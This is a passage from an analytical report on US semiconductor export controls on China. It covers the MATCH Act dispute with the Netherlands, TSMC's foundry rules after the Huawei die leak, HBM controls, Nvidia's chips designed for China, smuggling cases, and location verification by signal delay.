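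At least one leading American company broke the rules. In February 2026 BIS announced a penalty of about $252 million against Applied Materials and its South Korean subsidiary. The company had sent ion implanters, which fire charged atoms into silicon, to South Korea for assembly and then to SMIC without the licences it needed. It made 56 shipments, worth about $126 million, in 2021 and 2022. The penalty was twice the value of the goods and came years after SMIC had received them.

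SMIC has used its equipment to make advanced chips for Huawei. In 2023 TechInsights took apart a new Huawei phone and found a 7-nanometre processor that SMIC had made without EUV. Late in 2025 it found a newer phone chip made with an improved SMIC process. That chip still fell short of the 5-nanometre chips TSMC and Samsung had been making since 2020. SMIC had therefore kept improving, but more slowly than its foreign competitors.

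The number of AI chips is harder to establish. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 that year. In September 2025, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading model, the Ascend 910C, in 2026. If each has about 80% of the rated speed of an Nvidia H100, together they would equal about 480,000 H100s, roughly an eighth of the computing power that Epoch AI estimates Google alone had by the end of 2025.

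These figures are imprecise measures of SMIC's output. Huawei had good reason to sound ambitious, and American officials had reason to say their controls were working. Some of Huawei's chips also came from Taiwan, because it had obtained a large stock of processor silicon from TSMC through an intermediary. The Financial Times reported in early 2025 that about 40% of Huawei's most advanced AI chips were usable, double the share a year earlier. Poor yields were evidently limiting production, but they were improving.

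The controls seem to have limited the number of advanced chips China makes without stopping it from making them. CNAS wrote in April 2026 that China still could not produce them at scale. That is a success for a rule meant to keep a rival behind. A safety agreement that set a low limit on computing power would need tighter controls, since even a few hundred thousand chips could support a very large training run.

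### The MATCH Act's deadline

Members of Congress introduced the MATCH Act in both chambers in April 2026. In the past, the United States had tightened its own rules and given the Dutch and Japanese time to follow, as ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains. The bill would replace this with a deadline. The House version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), works as follows:

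1. Within 60 days of the law taking effect, American officials list the equipment and factories it covers. The equipment must include every immersion DUV machine, whatever its overlay.
2. Diplomats meanwhile ask allied governments to refuse sales of that equipment throughout China, and to refuse other exports and servicing to factories making advanced chips.
3. After 150 days, officials certify that every allied supplier country has done so, or name those that have not. They may extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if the allies are taking concrete steps.
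4. The United States then applies its own controls to equipment from the countries it has named. It can lift them if a country adopts matching rules, but must restore them if the country later weakens those rules.

The bill defines American jurisdiction so broadly that hardly any modern machine would fall outside it. It covers foreign equipment that has any controlled US content or contains a chip presumably designed or made with American technology. Servicing includes remote troubleshooting, software updates and training as well as repairs. The countrywide ban would exempt existing foreign-owned factories in China, and the whole law would expire after five years.

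An American order could hurt ASML even if Dutch law did not require the company to obey it. ChinaTalk notes that the United States could fine a company that ignored the rules, seize its assets or cut it off from American technology. Losing its Californian light sources would threaten far more of ASML's business than its sales to China.

The MATCH Act's sponsors mainly argue that rules on one country's companies leave Chinese factories free to buy from another's. Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act* says the bill would cut off all facilities run by five Chinese chipmakers, including SMIC and Huawei. CNAS adds that controls on machines last longer than controls on chips, because a smuggled chip wears out or becomes obsolete within a few years, while a lithography machine can keep producing new chips.

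Another, more immediate reason to act was that ASML planned to start shipping some DUV machines to China as early as that autumn, according to a letter from John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House China committee, reported in Bloomberg Government's *US Must Engage Dutch on Chip Tool Sales, House China Chair Warns* (2026). *US bill targets ASML’s immersion business in China with expanded export curbs* (van Gerven, 2026) reports that existing rules only partly restricted ASML's exports of immersion machines.

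Congress has since softened the bill. Reuters' *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure* says lawmakers dropped some restrictions after objections from allies and American technology companies, but kept the countrywide limit on immersion machines. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* reports that they also removed a blanket ban on tools that etch at very low temperatures. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), by December the bill would have required ASML to get American permission to service restricted machines, instead of banning that work outright. How much this helps ASML depends on how often Washington would grant permission.

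### The Dutch refusal

The Dutch government objects mainly to the United States making rules for Dutch exports. In June 2026 its trade minister, Sjoerdsma (2026), told parliament that the Netherlands shared its partners' concerns about uncontrolled exports of advanced chip technology, but that each country was responsible for its own laws. European export rules do not single out countries, and officials judge every application on its merits. The bill would require them to refuse by default any application to export an item on its list to China.

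The Dutch refusal grew blunter as the bill advanced. In November, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that a foreign ministry spokesperson had called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners". A week later Sjoerdsma told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that the bill could leave ASML unable to do business in China at all. He also said the cabinet was preparing for the bill to pass (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*).

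IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimated that up to $9 billion in sales was at risk. ASML already expected China's share of its revenue to fall to about 20% in 2026, but Quell notes that its third-quarter sales still reached a record €11.7 billion because of demand for AI. Chipmakers elsewhere are competing for machines, so ASML could probably replace some Chinese orders. Losing China would therefore hurt ASML less than in 2024, when China accounted for two-fifths of its machine sales.

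ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that limits on sales would only push Chinese rivals to build their own machines faster, Stanciuc reports. This is plausible because Chinese factories prefer proven ASML machines to domestic ones, and a ban would turn the factories into guaranteed customers for Chinese toolmakers. Those toolmakers would gain revenue and, perhaps more importantly, years of practice in real factories.

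CNAS replies that the current trade also helps Chinese rivals, because engineers learn from imported machines and from the people who service them. China was also spending tens of billions of dollars on its own chip industry before the strictest controls began. Both sides have a point, and which argument is stronger depends largely on timing. A ban would first reduce Chinese chip output, while the boost to Chinese toolmakers would take years to show. A ban therefore appeals more to someone who expects the next few years of AI to be decisive than to someone planning for 2040.

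The allies also object that Washington is asking their companies to give up Chinese revenue while American firms may still sell some advanced AI chips to China. CNAS supports the bill but concedes that this is "a hard ask" and says the United States should show that it will tighten its own chip controls too. A government that wants to use other countries' suppliers to enforce a safety agreement would face the same problem, because those countries would expect it to limit its own companies first.

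### Pax Silica and the defence bill

The Netherlands has tried to show that it can be a reliable partner without accepting the bill. In June 2026, Sjoerdsma met Commerce Secretary Lutnick and members of Congress in Washington to argue against the bill (van Gerven, 2026, *Dutch minister pushes back on US bid to tighten China chip controls*). On the same trip, the Netherlands joined Pax Silica, a group the US State Department launched in December 2025 to coordinate chip and AI supply chains and reduce reliance on China. Digital Pakistan describes this as an attempt to persuade Congress that the existing limits on ASML were enough.

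Washington gained the Netherlands, ASML's home state, as a member, but that did not stop the bill. In July the Senate's managers planned to add it and two bills on AI chips to the annual defence bill (Office of Senator Banks, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). The House Foreign Affairs Committee had already advanced its own versions. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so a measure attached to it has a much better chance of becoming law. China condemned the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

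On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding the three bills. Faisal describes him as the last lawmaker whose approval they needed. Within days Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, said the MATCH Act was too broad and might not be included in the defence bill. IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported on 8 December that Congress could postpone the act until the new year if lawmakers did not amend it in time. Sjoerdsma was returning to Washington to argue against it. Gallego still expected enough support in Congress to keep restricting China's access to advanced chip technology.

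## TSMC and the memory makers: controlling who may order chips

Limits on lithography machines restrict what Chinese factories can make, but a Chinese company can also send its design to a factory abroad. TSMC, the leading foundry, can enforce export rules by refusing particular customers or designs. Enforcement is harder for TSMC than for ASML, which sells a few dozen EUV machines a year to a handful of well-known buyers. TSMC has about 500 customers, and any of them could be ordering for somebody else.

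### How the United States cut Huawei off from TSMC

The United States put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, but TSMC kept making Huawei's chips. The listing applied only to items subject to US export regulations, and TSMC's chips had too little American content to reach the 25% de minimis threshold. Huawei was TSMC's second-largest customer that year and accounted for about 14% of TSMC's revenue.

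In May 2020 Washington wrote a version of the foreign direct product rule for Huawei. Any chip that Huawei had designed and a factory had made with American equipment now fell under US regulations, even if it never entered the United States. Because TSMC's factories used American tools and Huawei was on the Entity List, TSMC needed a US licence to ship these chips. Huawei could still buy standard chips designed by other companies, so in August Washington extended the rule to those as well. TSMC stopped all shipments to Huawei on 15 September 2020, according to TweakTown's *Huawei Ascend 910B AI chip has secret TSMC chip inside*.

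TSMC could not realistically have escaped the rule by removing its American tools, because that would have taken years and North American customers provided about 60% of its revenue. Losing Huawei cost TSMC little. Other customers took up the capacity, and TSMC's dollar revenue grew by about 31% in 2020.

### What Taiwan accepted

Taiwan's government let the United States decide whether TSMC, Taiwan's most important company, could serve one of its largest customers. It had strong reasons not to object because Taiwan relies on the United States for weapons and would need American help against a Chinese attack. Taiwan also had its own restrictions on moving advanced chip technology to China. TSMC had reason to stay on good terms with Washington too. It announced plans for a $12 billion factory in Arizona on the day the May 2020 rule came out.

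Taiwan was slower to write matching rules. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority* found in early 2025 that no American ally had anything like the foreign direct product rule or had publicly restricted sales to China's AI and chip companies by name. It concluded that allies usually had the legal power to control more chip technology, so their willingness and enforcement staff also mattered. Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to its list of restricted buyers in June 2025.

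A year later Taiwan was considering further curbs to align with the United States. The Business Times' *Taiwan eyes curbs on AI chip sales to China* (2026) reported that leaders in Taipei were uneasy about restricting the industry that had made Taiwan's stock market the world's fifth largest. Exporting AI chips to China without permission was still not a crime in Taiwan, so for six years the main law keeping TSMC's chips from Huawei had been American. Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms* reported that by October, following a tariff deal with Washington, the government was moving towards five-year prison terms for illicit exports of AI servers.

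### The TSMC chips in Huawei's processor

In October 2024 news broke that TechInsights had taken apart Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processor and found that TSMC had made its die, the piece of silicon that holds the circuit. Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Technologies’ Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* (2024) described this as a sign that China still struggled to make enough advanced chips itself. The finding also meant that TSMC had been supplying a company it had supposedly cut off four years earlier.

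SiliconANGLE's *TSMC notifies US of potential attempt to make Huawei chip* (2024) reported that TSMC had notified the US Commerce Department. TSMC also informed Taiwan's government, matched the die to an order from Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, and stopped supplying it. TrendForce's *Huawei’s Proxy Tactics for Advanced Chips Expose New U.S. Sanctions Loophole* (2024) cited industry sources who said Huawei used firms like Sophgo to place orders on its behalf. Sophgo denied any business with Huawei. According to PhoneArena's *U.S. will blacklist company whose TSMC chip was discovered in Huawei*, Huawei said TSMC had made no chips for it since the 2020 rules took effect.

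SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates that Huawei received more than 2.9 million TSMC dies through the leak. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* puts the figure at two million and reports that only about 75% of Huawei's AI chips survived advanced packaging. The newer Ascend 910C combines two dies, so after those losses the two estimates would leave enough for 750,000 to 1.1 million 910Cs. TechInsights later found TSMC dies in several 910C samples, according to Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025), although Tom's Hardware had doubted that the 910C used them at all.

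This stock helps explain why estimates of Huawei's output differ so much. SemiAnalysis, which included chips with TSMC dies, put the total at 507,000 chips for 2024 and 805,000 for 2025. The 2025 figure is about four times the maximum that BIS had told Congress Huawei could make that year. If SemiAnalysis's figures are right, the TSMC dies alone could have supplied nearly everything Huawei shipped in those two years. Huawei obtained those dies through a single deception, while SMIC was still struggling to make its own.

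In November 2024 the United States ordered TSMC to stop shipping advanced AI chips to Chinese customers, and in January 2025 it put Sophgo on the Entity List. Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more. The Commerce Department does not appear to have announced a penalty since.

### The foundry rule

BIS responded with a rule in January 2025 that changed what a foundry had to show. Before, TSMC could ship a chip unless it had reason to think the chip was restricted. Now BIS presumes that any advanced logic chip, roughly the 16-nanometre generation or newer, is a restricted data-centre chip. As WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025) explains, an exporter can overcome this presumption in three ways:

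| Who vouches for the chip | Main condition | For Chinese designers since November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| An approved or authorised designer | Designer attests that performance is below the limit | No mainland Chinese firm on the approved list |
| The foundry, if it packages the chip outside China and other arms-embargoed countries | Fewer than 30 billion transistors | Closed |
| An approved packaging company | Fewer than 30 billion transistors | Closed |

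The transistor limit is useful because a foundry can check it without trusting the customer. It multiplies the area of the silicon by the number of transistors its process fits into each square millimetre:

transistor count = die area × transistor density

A 500-square-millimetre die with 90 million transistors per square millimetre has about 45 billion, which is over the limit. The count covers everything in the finished package, so splitting a design across two smaller dies doesn't lower it. For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*.

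The rule also gives the American government information about orders. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, an authorised designer must complete a form about the chip's end users, and the foundry passes the form on to BIS.

But a transistor count does not identify the customer. A Chinese company could set up a firm in Southeast Asia and order several smaller chips, each below the limit, as 이 reported in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (2026). Enforcement was not guaranteed either. In August 2026, a member of the House was still calling on the government to enforce the rule, according to Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*.

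The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closed the second and third routes to designers based or headquartered in China or several other countries, including Singapore and Malaysia. The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026) reports that some Chinese AI chip designers had been using TSMC's 7-nanometre process until that day. TSMC has since told staff to halt affected orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer gets a US licence. These customers can generally still order 28- and 40-nanometre chips that use neither high-bandwidth memory nor advanced packaging.

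The approved designers include Nvidia, AMD, Apple and Taiwan's MediaTek. The rule does not limit how many chips they may order. A foundry could enforce such a limit easily enough, since it knows how many wafers each customer buys, but Washington has so far asked TSMC to restrict only other countries' designers.

### High-bandwidth memory

Huawei also needed high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for all those dies. Two of the three companies that make it at scale, SK Hynix and Samsung, are Korean. In December 2024 Washington required a licence to send HBM to China, and used the foreign direct product rule to cover memory made in South Korea. The control applies to stacks above a certain bandwidth density:

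bandwidth density = data moved per second ÷ area of the stack

The limit on memory bandwidth density is 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. A stack of HBM2E, which reached the market around 2020, moves about 460 gigabytes a second from roughly 110 square millimetres, so its density is about 4, or twice the limit. BIS said every HBM stack then in production exceeded the limit.

Reuters reported in August 2024 that Huawei, Baidu and other Chinese buyers were stockpiling Samsung's HBM in anticipation of the controls, and that China had provided about 30% of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of the year. SemiAnalysis later estimated that Huawei had obtained about 13 million stacks, enough for about 1.6 million Ascend 910C processors at eight stacks each. Sales to Huawei itself had been barred since 2020, so much of this memory presumably came through other buyers. The Ascend 910C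 samples that TechInsights examined in 2025 contained an older type of HBM.

The controls also left a gap for memory packaged with a processor, because officials classified the whole package by what the processor could do. SemiAnalysis reported in 2025 that someone had exploited this by using easily melted solder to attach Samsung's memory to cheap, weak chips. Buyers in China could then remove the memory and use it in AI processors.

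South Korea accepted the American rule but did not adopt a matching one at the time. Its trade ministry said it expected only a limited effect on Korean companies. Alan Estevez, then head of BIS, had urged the Korean companies at a conference in Washington that September to supply the United States and its allies instead of China. They had good reason to listen, because Samsung and SK Hynix both run large memory factories in China that depend on American permission to import equipment, and their biggest HBM customers are American. By 2026 they could sell all the HBM they made without China, so refusing Chinese orders cost them little.

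The November 2026 foundry restrictions may be harder on South Korea. Of the 24 packaging companies on the American approved list, six are Korean, and 이 reports worries that they and Samsung's foundry will lose business. But the South Korean government, like Taiwan's, has more to lose from a quarrel with Washington than from the restrictions.

Chinese memory makers have made progress but remain far behind. The leading one, CXMT, still had no measurable share of the HBM market in mid-2026. Making HBM requires thinning memory chips, running thousands of vertical wires through them and stacking eight or more, and one bad chip can ruin the stack. CXMT has been trying to produce HBM3, which SK Hynix started mass-producing in 2022. In September 2025 Huawei announced that its 2026 processors would use HBM of its own design, but it didn't say who would manufacture it.

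SemiAnalysis forecast that CXMT might make about two million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for only 250,000 of the 600,000 910C processors Huawei planned to make that year. The rest of the memory would have to come from the stockpile. By SemiAnalysis's estimates, Huawei used about 5.2 million stacks in 910C processors in 2025, or 40% of all the stacks it had obtained. Memory was therefore probably becoming a tighter limit on Huawei than processor dies by late 2026, and should remain so until CXMT can produce far more.

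### What a foundry can know, and why it would ask

A foundry sees the customer's layout and knows how many wafers it has made and where it sends them, but it does not see who uses the finished chips. TSMC told investors in 2025 that its place in the supply chain limits what it can learn about those users.

Still, TSMC could probably have caught the Sophgo order. It had made the original Ascend 910 for Huawei before the ban, and Sophgo's chip closely resembled it, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments*. Comparing new orders with old Huawei designs might have revealed the match. Foundries guard their customers' designs carefully, even from their own staff, so someone would have had to set up such a comparison deliberately. The order's size was another warning. A wafer holds roughly 100 dies of this size, so 2.9 million dies would have taken about 29,000 wafers. A small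 designer that suddenly needs that many large AI chips should be able to say who is buying them.

TSMC had little financial reason to question the order. Its 7-nanometre lines had spare capacity when it began making these dies in 2023, so it would have welcomed a large order. The possible fine was also small relative to its revenue. US law allows a fine of up to twice the value of the goods, so a maximum fine of $1 billion would correspond to about $500 million in sales, while TSMC's revenue in 2024 was around $90 billion. Washington could do far more damage by cutting TSMC off from American tools, but that threat is hard to believe because it would also stop production for Nvidia and Apple.

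Companies have a reason to report violations they discover. The German company Bosch sold Huawei $72 million of controlled goods and software between 2020 and 2024, and agreed to pay a $36 million penalty (Morales, *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for $72 million in ‘illicit’ sales*, 2026). It avoided criminal prosecution because it cooperated, according to Law360's *Bosch Receives First DOJ Declination Under New Policy*. Bosch's penalty was half the value of its sales, whereas Applied Materials paid twice the value of its shipments to SMIC. The lower penalty rewards companies for confessing, but it also reduces the amount they stand to lose by not checking their sales beforehand.

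The November 2026 rule depends less on a foundry's willingness to investigate its customers, because TSMC must now refuse an affected Chinese customer unless it has a licence or an exception applies. The Straits Times reports that TSMC's new guidance also calls for closer checks on customers' parent companies, major shareholders, packaging firms and shipping routes. The checks also cover orders placed through subsidiaries and intermediaries in Taiwan, the United States, Europe, Japan and Southeast Asia.

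Washington has suspended a rule that would have made ownership matter more by automatically extending Entity List restrictions to affiliates. The suspension is part of a trade truce with China, according to DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026). Designers in most other countries can also still use TSMC's own transistor check. A front company in Europe or Japan could use it if its Chinese owner stayed hidden, and TSMC would have to find that owner without a government's police powers.

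## Nvidia and the tracking of chips after sale

TSMC's new checks cover who orders a chip, but Nvidia also has to worry about where its products go after it sells them. US rules have barred Nvidia from selling its best chips in China since 2022. It responded by designing weaker chips for Chinese buyers and lobbying for permission to sell stronger ones. Meanwhile, smugglers have brought in the chips that Nvidia could not sell there.

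### Why finished chips are hard to control

A server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips weighs about 130 kilograms, less than a thousandth as much as an EUV machine. It costs a few hundred thousand dollars and can run for years without a visit from Nvidia's engineers. Nvidia sells millions of AI chips a year, so diverting even a small share would involve a large number of chips. If barred buyers got 2% of 5 million chips, they would have 100,000, nearly 50 times the 2,048 that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model, released in late 2024.

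Nvidia also quickly loses track of its chips. It sells many of them to server makers, which sell the servers to distributors or data-centre operators, which may resell them. The later owners have no contract with Nvidia. If one of them ships a server to China, Nvidia may never find out.

A Chinese company can also use a chip without importing it by renting time on it over the internet. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott cited reports that Chinese developers were using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand this way (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). American rules mostly allowed this until the licensing rule of November 2026.

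Renting chips is easier to stop than smuggling them, because the data centre's operator can cut the customer off. But the operator has to know who the customer is, and may prefer not to ask.

### Chips designed to fit the rules

The American rule of October 2022 covered a data-centre chip only if it reached two limits. One was a link speed of 600 gigabytes a second, which is how fast the chip exchanges data with other chips. The other was a score of 4,800 for processing performance:

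processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bits in each number

Nvidia's A100 does 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a score of 4,992. Its link speed was exactly 600, so it reached both limits. Nvidia cut the link speed to 400 and sold the result in China as the A800. In 2023 it made a similar change to its newer H100 and called the result the H800.

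A slower link matters most in training, when thousands of chips constantly exchange results. Good engineers can work around much of the delay, as DeepSeek did when it trained V3 on H800s.

In October 2023 the United States dropped the link-speed test, which brought the A800 and H800 under control. It also added a measure meant to stop companies from combining many small chips:

performance density = processing performance ÷ area of the die in square millimetres

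A data-centre chip now needed a licence if it scored at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with a density of 5.92 or more. Exporters had to notify BIS before shipping chips in a lower tier, which began at a score of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or a score of 1,600 with a density of 3.2. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored 2,368 and had a density of 2.9, based on a die of about 814 square millimetres. It fell just below the lower tier, so it needed neither a licence nor notification under these rules.

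These are approximate figures from Nvidia's published specifications:

| Chip | Processing performance | Link speed (GB per second) | Memory speed (TB per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2.0 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 2.0 |
| H100 | 15,800 | 900 | 3.4 |
| H800 | 15,800 | 400 | 3.4 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4.0 |
| H200 | 15,800 | 900 | 4.8 |

The H20 has about 15% of the H100's processing performance, which makes it a poor chip for training. But its memory is faster, and memory speed often matters more when a company runs a finished model for its users. The 2023 limits did not restrict memory speed.

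A chip designer can tell from a published export limit exactly what it may build, and the US government took a year to close the first gap in its limits. In April 2025 it closed the next gap by requiring a licence for the H20, and Nvidia took a charge of about $4.5 billion for inventory and orders it could no longer use. The government decided in July to allow sales, and in August Nvidia agreed to give it 15% of the revenue from them. By then Chinese regulators had summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 contained a back door, a hidden means of outside access, and were discouraging companies from buying it. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter that ended in October.

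### Licensed sales of the H200

In December 2025, two months after meeting Xi Jinping in South Korea, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25% of the proceeds, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). BIS wrote this into its rules in January 2026, agreeing to consider applications case by case for chips with a processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6.5 terabytes a second. The H200 qualified, but Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, with a processing performance of about 36,000, did not.

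The licences required Nvidia to show that the sales would not leave American customers short, and limited its shipments to China to half the volume it sold in the United States. An independent American laboratory had to test the chips, and buyers had to have procedures to stop barred users from gaining remote access.

The US government collected the payment as an import tariff because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. TSMC made the chips in Taiwan, and Nvidia brought them into the United States, where the government charged a 25% tariff before they went on to China. The arrangement gave the government a financial interest in sales it had previously refused on security grounds.

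China then limited the trade. The Reuters story *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that Washington had approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Beijing withheld permission for large-scale imports. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, while around 600,000 sat in Hong Kong.

The estimate of 600,000 H200s is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At roughly $25,000 each, those chips would cost $15 billion, but Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of this generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Either most of the sales came in earlier quarters or the estimate is too high. American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so any licensed chips stored there have already passed the main American check.

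On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped these shipments and had no current plans for more. She gave no reason. Her predecessor, Jensen Huang, had resigned days earlier over a scandal connected with chip smuggling, and the new rule on remote access had just come out. But Nvidia also had an ordinary commercial reason to stop, since so many chips were apparently waiting for Beijing's approval.

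### Estimates of smuggling and the prosecutions

CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide in large part because the researchers relied on public reports and had to allow for unreported smuggling.

In July 2025 the *Financial Times* concluded from sales contracts, company filings and interviews with people in the trade that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in the three months after Washington restricted the H20. At about $40,000 a chip, including a share of the server, that is some 25,000 chips. The same rate over a full year would give 100,000, well within the CNAS range. The three months may have been unusually busy, though, because Chinese buyers had just lost their legal supply.

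Nvidia's billing records cannot show where its chips are. The company billed about 18% of its sales to Singapore in its 2025 financial year, which led some people to suspect large-scale diversion. Nvidia replied that it had shipped less than 2% there, since many customers pay through a Singapore office and take delivery elsewhere. This is a normal business practice.

The criminal cases provide firmer evidence about particular shipments:

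| Case announced | What prosecutors said | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025, California | Two people exported H100s and other chips without licences | tens of millions of dollars |
| November 2025, Florida | Four people sent A100s to China and tried to send newer chips | 400 A100s delivered |
| December 2025, Texas | A company and its owner, who pleaded guilty, exported or tried to export H100s and H200s | at least $160 million |
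| March 2026, New York | Three people linked to the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, diverted servers through a company in Southeast Asia | $2.5 billion sold to that company, at least $510 million of it diverted within a few weeks |

The New York case is by far the largest, though its charges are unproven. If prosecutors are right, the lower end of CNAS's range looks much too low for the years since 2024. At $40,000 each, the $510 million alone would have bought nearly 13,000 chips, and the full $2.5 billion about 62,000.

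As in the Toshiba affair, people in these cases gave false descriptions of the goods or the buyer and sent shipments through countries where a sale was lawful. In the New York case, prosecutors say, the group also used dummy servers to fool inspectors after the real ones had gone, a substitution that an inspector who only counts boxes could miss.

BIS has continued to add restrictions. Nash (2026) reports in *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* that by late November 2026 the Commerce Department had restricted seven Asian firms and federal investigators were looking into whether chips had been unlawfully rerouted. Restricting a firm stops its future purchases but does not recover chips it already has.

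### The allegations about Megaspeed

The assets of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that runs data centres with Nvidia chips, rose from $32.9 million in 2023 to $2.98 billion in 2024, according to Singaporean company records cited in Tatlow (2026), *The Nvidia 'spy' was real, but China export controls are realer*. Its revenue rose from almost nothing to $294 million. Singapore's authorities have investigated the company over alleged financial improprieties, and American investigators have looked into whether it diverted Nvidia chips to China.

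Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. One of its directors, Tan Yong Pong, said in November 2026 that it takes its duties under US export law "extremely seriously" and was ready to cooperate fully with American investigators. Huang told Congress on 1 December that he did not believe the company had diverted chips to China (Stanciuc, 2026, *Jensen Huang tells Congress ‘national security must set the boundaries’*). He is hardly a neutral witness, since Nvidia sold Megaspeed the chips and he had an undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom press reports linked to Chinese intelligence. The US intelligence community has made no official finding about her, and Beijing rejects the charge.

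Megaspeed's growth does not prove that it smuggled anything. A company that buys many expensive chips to rent out would have similar accounts, because it pays for the chips before it earns the rent. If Megaspeed kept its chips in Southeast Asia and rented them to Chinese customers before November 2026, it may have broken no American rule. The important question is whether the chips are still in the data centres that were supposed to receive them, which an investigator can check by serial number but the public cannot.

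### Nvidia's denial, lobbying and change of position

Nvidia gets paid when it first sells a chip, whether or not the chip is later smuggled. Stricter checks cost it money and may drive away customers, so it had little commercial reason to look hard for diversion. According to The Straits Times' *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China’s access* (2026), Huang and Nvidia had argued that there was no such smuggling until the Justice Department brought smuggling charges in 2025. At the hearing on 3 December 2026, Huang acknowledged that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China.

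Nvidia also lobbied in 2025, with the White House's support, to remove the GAIN AI Act from the annual defence bill. The measure would have given American customers priority over buyers in China. Jim Banks, the Republican senator behind it, told Huang at the hearing that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to oppose it, Faisal reports.

Huang argued that selling to China would keep its companies dependent on American technology and give them less reason to develop their own. In April 2026 he called conceding the Chinese market "a disservice to our country" (Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026)). ASML makes a similar argument about its older machines. The argument has become less convincing for chips, since Beijing has restricted H200 imports to build up its own industry even when Washington was willing to allow sales.

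The company's position changed in November 2026. On the day it announced the end of H200 shipments, it also set up a board committee to oversee national security policy and export controls. Its board brought Huang back 11 days after he resigned, and on 30 November, the day before his first hearing in Congress, he announced a wider compliance programme. Stepansky (2026), in *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings*, describes its main terms:

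- Companies that rent out Nvidia's chips must use a special tool to verify the identity and location of the people using them.
- Nvidia will apply the new American licensing rule to data centres around the world that supply computing power to restricted countries.
- Nvidia will support efforts in Congress to limit which chips companies may export to countries of concern, and how many.

Faisal reports that the first requirement obliges rental companies outside the United States to adopt Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software, which can also track the chips for American government audits.

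Nvidia can impose these terms because its customers have few other sources of chips of the same quality. A rental company that refuses could lose its next order. Withholding chips could be more effective than a government fine, and Nvidia does not need a foreign government's permission to do it. But Nvidia has less leverage over a company that already has all the chips it needs or bought them second-hand.

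The programme also came under heavy political pressure. Nvidia had lost more than $2 trillion in market value since its October peak, ABC News reports, though the scandal may not explain all of the loss. The administration was less hostile than Congress. Trump defended Huang and publicly pushed for his return, and his officials had eased the export rules after Nvidia lobbied them. A company that can influence its own government's rules may enforce them strictly only while someone else, in this case Congress, threatens to write stricter ones.

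### Location verification by signal delay

Location verification is a check, built into a chip or its software, of where the chip is. A satellite receiver would work badly inside a metal server in a windowless building, and its owner could feed it a false signal. A more promising method measures how long the chip takes to answer a message:

1. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number.
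2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature, which shows that the right chip answered, and measures how long the exchange took.

No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. The time therefore sets a maximum distance:

maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

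If a signal takes 10 milliseconds to travel from a server to a chip and back, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, the distance light covers in 5 milliseconds. A chip that close to a server in Singapore can't be in China, since even the southern tip of Hainan is about 2,000 kilometres away. In practice the chip is probably much closer, because light travels through optical fibre at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum and internet cables rarely run straight.

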